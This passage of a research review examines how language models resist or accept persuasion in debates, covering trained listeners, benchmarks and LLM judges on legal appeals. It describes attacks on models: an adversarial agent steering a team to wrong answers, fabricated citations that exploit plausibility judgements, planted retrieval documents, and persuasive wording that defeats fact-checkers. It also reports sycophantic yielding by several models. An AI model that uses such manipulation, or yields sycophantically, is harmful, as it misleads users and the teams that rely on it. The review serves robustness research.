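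Cai argues that a model's earlier refusals normally protect it, because it tends to stay consistent with them. The experiment wiped every listener's memory, so it can't show how large that protection is. The idea fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it. The protection would also matter for PBT, whose models always see their own earlier turns. Some of their resistance might disappear if the persuader could start a new conversation after each failure.

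### An adversary inside the team

A persuader can also influence a debate team through its other members. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) placed one adversary in a group of debating models and had it argue for wrong answers with coherent, confident messages. The adversary reduced the team's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, nor did simple defensive prompts.

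An adversary that always argues for a wrong answer never offers its listeners a correct one to accept, so the accuracy of a single model facing it alone falls to pR, its starting accuracy times its resistance. If Llama-3.1-70B kept the resistance it showed on trivia, its accuracy would fall from 73% to about 40% without PBT and about 59% with it. To lose no more than 10 points, it would need a resistance of about 86%. In a real team, other members might defend the right answer or repeat the adversary's.

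Agreement on wrong answers is a particular danger for methods that learn from a group's majority, such as MACA. If an adversary took part in the training debates and persuaded most of the group of a wrong answer, these methods could treat that answer as an example of good behaviour.

*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* reports more hopeful results for prompts. In its experiments, a team leader discussed an engineering problem with an advisor who was trying to mislead it, and the wording of the leader's prompt strongly affected the outcome. However, the standard prompt warns the leader that its advisor is misleading, whereas a member of a real team would have to find out how reliable the advisor is. A leader given the same warning about an honest advisor might reject good advice.

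### What happens to a trained listener is unknown

Ju and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and Cai all used released models as listeners, without training them to resist persuasion or to balance resistance with acceptance. The defences that Kraidia and colleagues discuss are prompts and changes to the size or length of the debate. Trained listeners have mostly faced scripted persuasion, as in the tests of PBT, Holistic DPO and the models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned.

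There seems to be no published test of a listener with balanced training against an optimised persuader it didn't train against. Strong results against scripts, such as Llama-3.1-70B's low misinformation rate on FARM after PBT, give little idea of how one would do against such a persuader. As in the example of the two listeners, the rate doesn't show whether the failures depend on the question or on the message.

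The studies of optimised persuaders also don't measure whether models accept a persuader who is right. Cai's persuaders and those of Ju and colleagues argued only for false answers. In the Old Bailey games, the prosecutor always argues for conviction and nobody scores the juror's verdict as right or wrong, so a large change of belief could be a mistake or a sensible response to strong evidence.

Much of what a proper test needs already exists. Ju and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B persuader appears to have been trained against the same base model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with PBT. Researchers could test that persuader on the PBT version, then train it further against that version and measure how much resistance remains. In half the conversations, the persuader should argue for the right answer to a listener that started with a wrong one. If the listener rejected the true answers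 as well as the false ones, it would only have learned to reject whatever a skilled persuader argues for.

### Invented evidence and the plausibility rule

If a listener accepts whichever of two answers seems more plausible, a persuader can mislead it by inventing evidence that makes the false answer seem more plausible.

Bayes' theorem shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the listener gives its own answer, A, a 90% chance of being true and the peer's answer, B, a 10% chance. It treats a citation as eight times as likely to appear if B is true as if B is false. One citation then raises B to 47%, and a second raises it to 88%. But a persuader that invents citations can produce them just as easily for a false answer, so the correct factor is 1 and B should stay at 10%. The listener calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that citations are more likely to appear when the answer is true.

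Persuaders can train directly on the listener's plausibility judgements. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuader after each turn for the change in the listener's belief, measured from the listener model's internal probabilities. This worked better than rewarding only the final outcome. The plausibility rule depends on the same kind of probability.

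*The Facade of Truth* (2026) provides the best direct evidence. It measures how often models recognise false claims as misinformation after seeing fabricated evidence. The table gives its results for realistic misinformation, first with baseline fabricated evidence and then after one and two rounds of the paper's method.

| Model | No fabricated evidence | Baseline | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
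| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.6% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.4% | 87.6% | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen-turbo | 99.2% | 94.8% | 66.4% | 59.2% |

GPT-5, released in 2025, was almost unaffected by the baseline evidence but lost about a third of its accuracy after one round of the stronger method. A test with only the baseline evidence would have made it look nearly immune. However, all the claims are false, so a model that called every claim misinformation would score 100%. The figures therefore don't show how well the models accept true claims with real evidence.

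Other results make the argument less certain. In the Old Bailey games, inventing evidence was among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate strategies, including logical argument. False authority apparently doesn't work on every listener. Instructing Ju and colleagues' untrained persuaders to appeal to authority raised Llama's success by 4 points but lowered Qwen's by 2 and Falcon's by almost 7.

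Stengel-Eskin and colleagues leave unclear whether they measured plausibility for PBT with or without the dialogue. This matters because an invented source could have affected the result if they included the dialogue. If they left it out, the model's decisions depended almost entirely on its prior beliefs, so invented evidence would do little harm, but real evidence for a surprising answer would also do little good. Measuring plausibility before and after an invented citation would settle the question with little effort.

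### Checking outside the conversation

The natural defense is for the listener to check the evidence against a source the persuader doesn't control. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one until someone checks it. Training the listener to discount citations wouldn't solve this, because it would discount real ones too and accept fewer true corrections. Looking up the source could help it both resist wrong peers and accept right ones, because it could then tell fabricated citations from real ones.

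A peer may vouch for evidence it has invented, so asking it whether the evidence is true is not a reliable check. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutors whether certain invented claims were true. The prosecutors became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes when asked mid-trial than when asked the question on its own.

In the same experiment, a model with the evidence list could recognise false claims from later in training more easily than earlier ones, even though the juror found the later prosecutors far more persuasive. Extra training made the prosecutors almost perfect at spotting fabrications but barely reduced their use of misleading strategies. A listener with the same skill and the same list might do well, but Wei and colleagues trained only the persuaders. Checking only that a source exists would miss many lies, because persuaders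 can misrepresent real evidence as well as invent it.

Researchers have tried outside evidence in related settings, with discouraging results. Kraidia and colleagues found that adding retrieval to the debate could strengthen the adversary by making flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material was poor. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), optimised persuasive wording made automated fact-checkers fail even when they had the correct evidence. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also describes attacks that plant false documents in the collections a system searches or make the correct ones harder to find.

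These failures don't refute the reply. In the debate experiment, retrieval seems to have added more persuasive material but no reliable way to judge it, and the fact-checkers had no balanced training. Nobody appears to have combined such training with an independent check and tested the combination against an optimised persuader. The trained listener would have to learn when a check is worth the effort, and to give its result more weight than the argument that prompted the check.

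## Tasks without a short checkable answer

Much of the work that people might give to a team of models, such as making plans, giving advice or deciding legal cases, can be done better or worse but has no list of accepted answers for checking which peer was right. Most of the training methods described so far need such a list, and so do most of the tests.

### What the answer key does in training

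PBT scores replies against a list of accepted answers, so whether training rewards a model for yielding depends on that list. In the dialogue about the Bond themes, model B learns to give up McCartney only because the accepted answer is Bassey. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a reply that merely disagrees can score well if a correct answer comes later in the dialogue tree. The credit for disagreeing still comes only from that later short answer.

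The correctness rewards in GRPO and self-debate training also need a short answer that a program can check against a key. MACA uses the majority's answer instead of a key, but a program must still count matching answers to find the majority. Three plans for the same project would rarely match closely enough for this to work.

### What closed versions leave out

Researchers often test open-ended tasks by turning them into questions with short, checkable answers. In KAIROS, for example, models judge whether a practical problem can be solved instead of solving it, and predict a program's output instead of writing a program.

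Short checkable answers are easy to score, but they only let the model keep its answer or change it. The model can't accept half of an argument, combine two proposals or keep its conclusion for a better reason. If a peer corrects one step of a calculation and the result stays the same, the test counts the model as having resisted, even if it accepted the correction.

Answer options also help the model by limiting what it has to consider. The models that Hussain and Nielbo tested gave up far more correct answers on SimpleQA, which has no options, than on multiple-choice MMLU, though the questions also differ in other ways.

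### A disagreement over a plan

Suppose a charity asks two agents how to move its donor records to a new system. Agent A recommends moving everything in one weekend, just before the charity's annual appeal. Agent B recommends moving the records in stages over three months, because a trial import lost some of them.

The failed trial is a good reason to worry about A's plan, but it doesn't show that B's plan is best, since staff would have to run two systems during the appeal. A could reasonably respond in several ways, and a grader that checks only which side A is on would misjudge most of them.

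| A's next reply | What A did with the argument | What the grader would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weekend, but repair the import, repeat the trial and make a backup | Used it to improve the plan | No change of position |
| Move everything in one weekend after the appeal | Used it, and avoided the problem with B's plan | Neutral or unclear |
| Adopt B's plan and apologise, without giving a reason | Possibly nothing beyond giving in | Change of position |
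| Praise B's point and repeat the original plan | Nothing | No change, or partial agreement |

On a closed question, accepting an argument means adopting the peer's answer. A more sensible definition here would be that A accepts an argument if it changes the affected parts of its advice by roughly as much as the argument justifies. By that definition, A accepts B's argument in the first two replies but may not in the third.

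A grader could test this with a second version of the conversation in which the trial import loses nothing but B argues just as firmly for a gradual move. If A gives the same advice in both versions, it probably isn't using the trial result. This test works without anyone knowing which plan is best, but someone still has to decide that the trial result should matter.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

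One substitute for an answer key is the model's own set of probabilities. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing E:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

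Suppose A thinks the weekend move has an 80% chance of succeeding. A also thinks the trial has a 20% chance of failing if the move will succeed, and a 60% chance if it won't. If the trial fails, A should lower its estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. A much higher or lower estimate would be inconsistent with those probabilities.

Atwell and colleagues measure deference by comparing the model's estimates when nobody has given an opinion, when a named third person believes that X will happen, and when the user believes it. The third person is a control, because anyone's opinion might be evidence. The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a particular country would find it acceptable.

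Attributing the belief to the user instead of a third person raised the log-odds of X by 1.16 in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from 2024, but by less than 0.1 in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If the estimate started at 57%, a shift of 1.16 would raise it to 81%, and a shift of 0.07 would raise it to 59%.

The method needs no answer key, but it has other weaknesses. Even without anyone's opinion in the prompt, the models' estimates differed from those implied by their own numbers by a root-mean-square error of 20 to 45 points, depending on the model. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by no more than 6 points. A model can also be consistent and wrong, for example if it greatly overestimates how reliable a fabricated source is. The question must also have a yes-or-no form, so BASIL could check A's estimate of whether the weekend move will work, but not whether A has written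 a good plan.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B to be more consistent. BayesSFT fine-tunes it on the 600 estimates that best fit Bayes' theorem. BayesDPO trains it on pairs of estimates to prefer the one that fits the theorem better. The table gives the change in log-odds from each kind of opinion, for a single estimate and for five sampled estimates.

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | Single: third person's opinion | Single: user instead of third person | Five: third person's opinion | Five: user instead of third person |
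|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Both methods reduced the extra weight the model gave an opinion because it came from the user, but BayesSFT made the model much more responsive to a third person's opinion. With five estimates, the total effect of the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 after BayesDPO.

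The training target is also questionable for debate because it is the same whether or not someone has expressed an opinion. A model that learned it perfectly would give a bare opinion no weight as evidence, so it would ignore disagreement from a peer that is nearly always right unless the peer gave a reason.

### Rewarding resistance and use of evidence separately

For their two-sided reward, Mohsin and colleagues use the model's response to each of two opposing passages of evidence, without any pressure from the user, as the reference for that passage. When the user pushes a position, training rewards the model for staying close to the reference.

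A language classifier makes the comparison by estimating whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. One part of the reward falls when the new response contradicts the reference, and another rises when the reference supports the new response. Other parts reward the model for siding with the opposing passage and penalise it for hedging or agreeing with the user's opinion. For A in the charity example, the reference would be its advice after reading about the failed trial but before B started insisting.

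On opinion topics, the average share of responses that kept the reference position under pressure rose from 94.2% to 96.6% across seven open models. Most of the untrained models already kept their positions under this kind of pressure, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with parts of the reward removed one at a time. Without the pressure term, the contradiction score between responses under low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while agreement with the reference barely changed. Without the evidence term, agreement with the reference fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while the contradiction score stayed low. This suggests training can target the two behaviours separately. The paper reports identical scores for the fully trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual and opinion topics, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

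The classifier may also be unreliable on long responses. After training, the average support score was only about 0.09 to 0.18, and very few responses counted as contradicting the reference, so the classifier apparently labeled most pairs of responses neutral. It could easily miss the backup and second trial that A added to its plan.

The reference records how the model responds to the evidence without pressure, so training rewards a model for sticking to a poor conclusion it drew from a passage. The reference also suits a user who offers only authority, whereas a peer in a debate often offers pressure and evidence in the same message. In that case, no unpressured response shows how far the model should move.

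### Counting changes of position

In free-form tests, the model writes an open-ended response and another model judges its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 prompts with five turns each, covering debates, unethical stereotypes and questions with false premises. The benchmark measures how many turns pass before the model abandons its position and how often the position changes.

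According to *FIGS* (2026), the user in the debates repeats the same general disagreement every round and never gives a valid reason to change. GPT-4o labels each reply as aligned with the model's assigned position, neutral towards it or against it. A model that never changes its position therefore scores best, and the test can't distinguish healthy resistance from a refusal to listen. Because GPT-4o sees each reply in isolation, it can also miss a model that gradually softens its position without changing sides. *FIGS* treats holding firm against pressure without valid reasons and updating on valid reasons as separate behaviours, which is much closer to balanced training.

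*SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses SYCON Bench to evaluate a method that steers a model's internal activity. The benchmark's blind spot is more serious here, because steering that made a model stubborn could look like an improvement.

### Legal disputes with two advocates

Legal cases are a useful middle ground, because the arguments are open-ended but the judge must choose a side. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied language models as legal decision tools in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, and treated these as cases with no agreed right answer.

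GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The judges were 20 configurations of models, almost all from 2025. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments would favour each advocate about half the time. The study measures persuadability as the distance from that even split:

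persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

The choice of advocate affected the decisions of every judge tested. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91%.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. The first swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The second gave each judge only an argument against the decision it had reached on its own. In one version of the second test, the conversation also included the judge's earlier decision.

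| Judge | Stronger advocate wins (most unequal pair) | Decision changes when order is swapped | Changes after one-sided argument | Changes when earlier decision is also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning (3, then 3.1) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat (3.1) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
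| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano seems to have often chosen almost at random, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. The other columns show that it changed its decision in most trials when the order was swapped, and that it usually accepted a one-sided argument. A judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones won't consistently favour the stronger advocate, so a low persuadability score can result from random choices as well as from firm judgement.

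Some decisions change after the order is swapped only because a model's answers vary randomly between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual decision 92% of the time, so two runs would differ in up to about 15% of cases. Its decisions changed in 11% of cases after the swap, which is no evidence that order mattered. For GPT-5-nano, the same calculation gives about 40%, but 58% of its decisions changed, which probably reflects an effect of order.

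Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials after reading a one-sided argument, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 3, which was less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible.

Better legal content explains part of what persuaded the judges. An advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often than it lost against the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons. But its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one result was statistically significant on its own. The effect of the number of arguments varied by judge. Qwen3-8B with reasoning favoured the side with more arguments in 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 43% to 45%.

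Human experts would not easily provide an answer key either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. If developers trained a judge on one graduate's preferences, the other graduate might disagree with almost half of its training examples.

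Suttle and Lillis don't claim that there is a correct level of persuadability. A judge should give weight to a good point that GPT-5.1 finds and GPT-4o misses, but not to more fluent writing alone. The win rates combine the effects of better points and more fluent writing, and separating them would require arguments that differ in only one of these respects.

### Has balanced training been tested on open tasks?

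No one seems to have published a test of whether balanced training on closed questions carries over to open-ended tasks. The tests of PBT, Holistic DPO, GRPO in KAIROS and self-debate training all end in an answer that a program can check. Liu and colleagues did test self-debate models on people's preferences between chatbot replies, but the models only had to choose a reply.

The closest evidence comes from Mohsin and colleagues, who tested their models on ELEPHANT, which measures how models flatter users in open-ended advice. Scores for two habits, validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance, improved by 11 to 18 points. The models did not become better at questioning the user's framing or at resisting moral sycophancy. In the charity example, the framing might be that the records must move before the appeal. A model that never questions this could weigh every other argument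 well and still give poor advice. Half of the training topics were opinion or political questions, so this isn't a test of transfer from closed to open tasks. The scores also don't measure whether the models accept sound arguments.

The plausibility rule is a reason to doubt that PBT would transfer easily. The rule compares how likely the model finds two short answers, but the probability of a whole plan depends heavily on its length and wording. A model could find one plan more probable than another just because its wording is more familiar.

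The legal cases would be a practical first test, because the model still chooses between two names and Suttle and Lillis have made their materials public. Researchers could have Llama-3.1-70B judge the cases before and after PBT, with the best legal point removed from some arguments. If balanced training transfers, the trained judge should change its decision less often when researchers swap the order, but still favour the stronger argument. A test on plans or advice would also need paired evidence, as in the two versions of the trial import, and a grader that can recognise a better plan when neither agent has changed sides.
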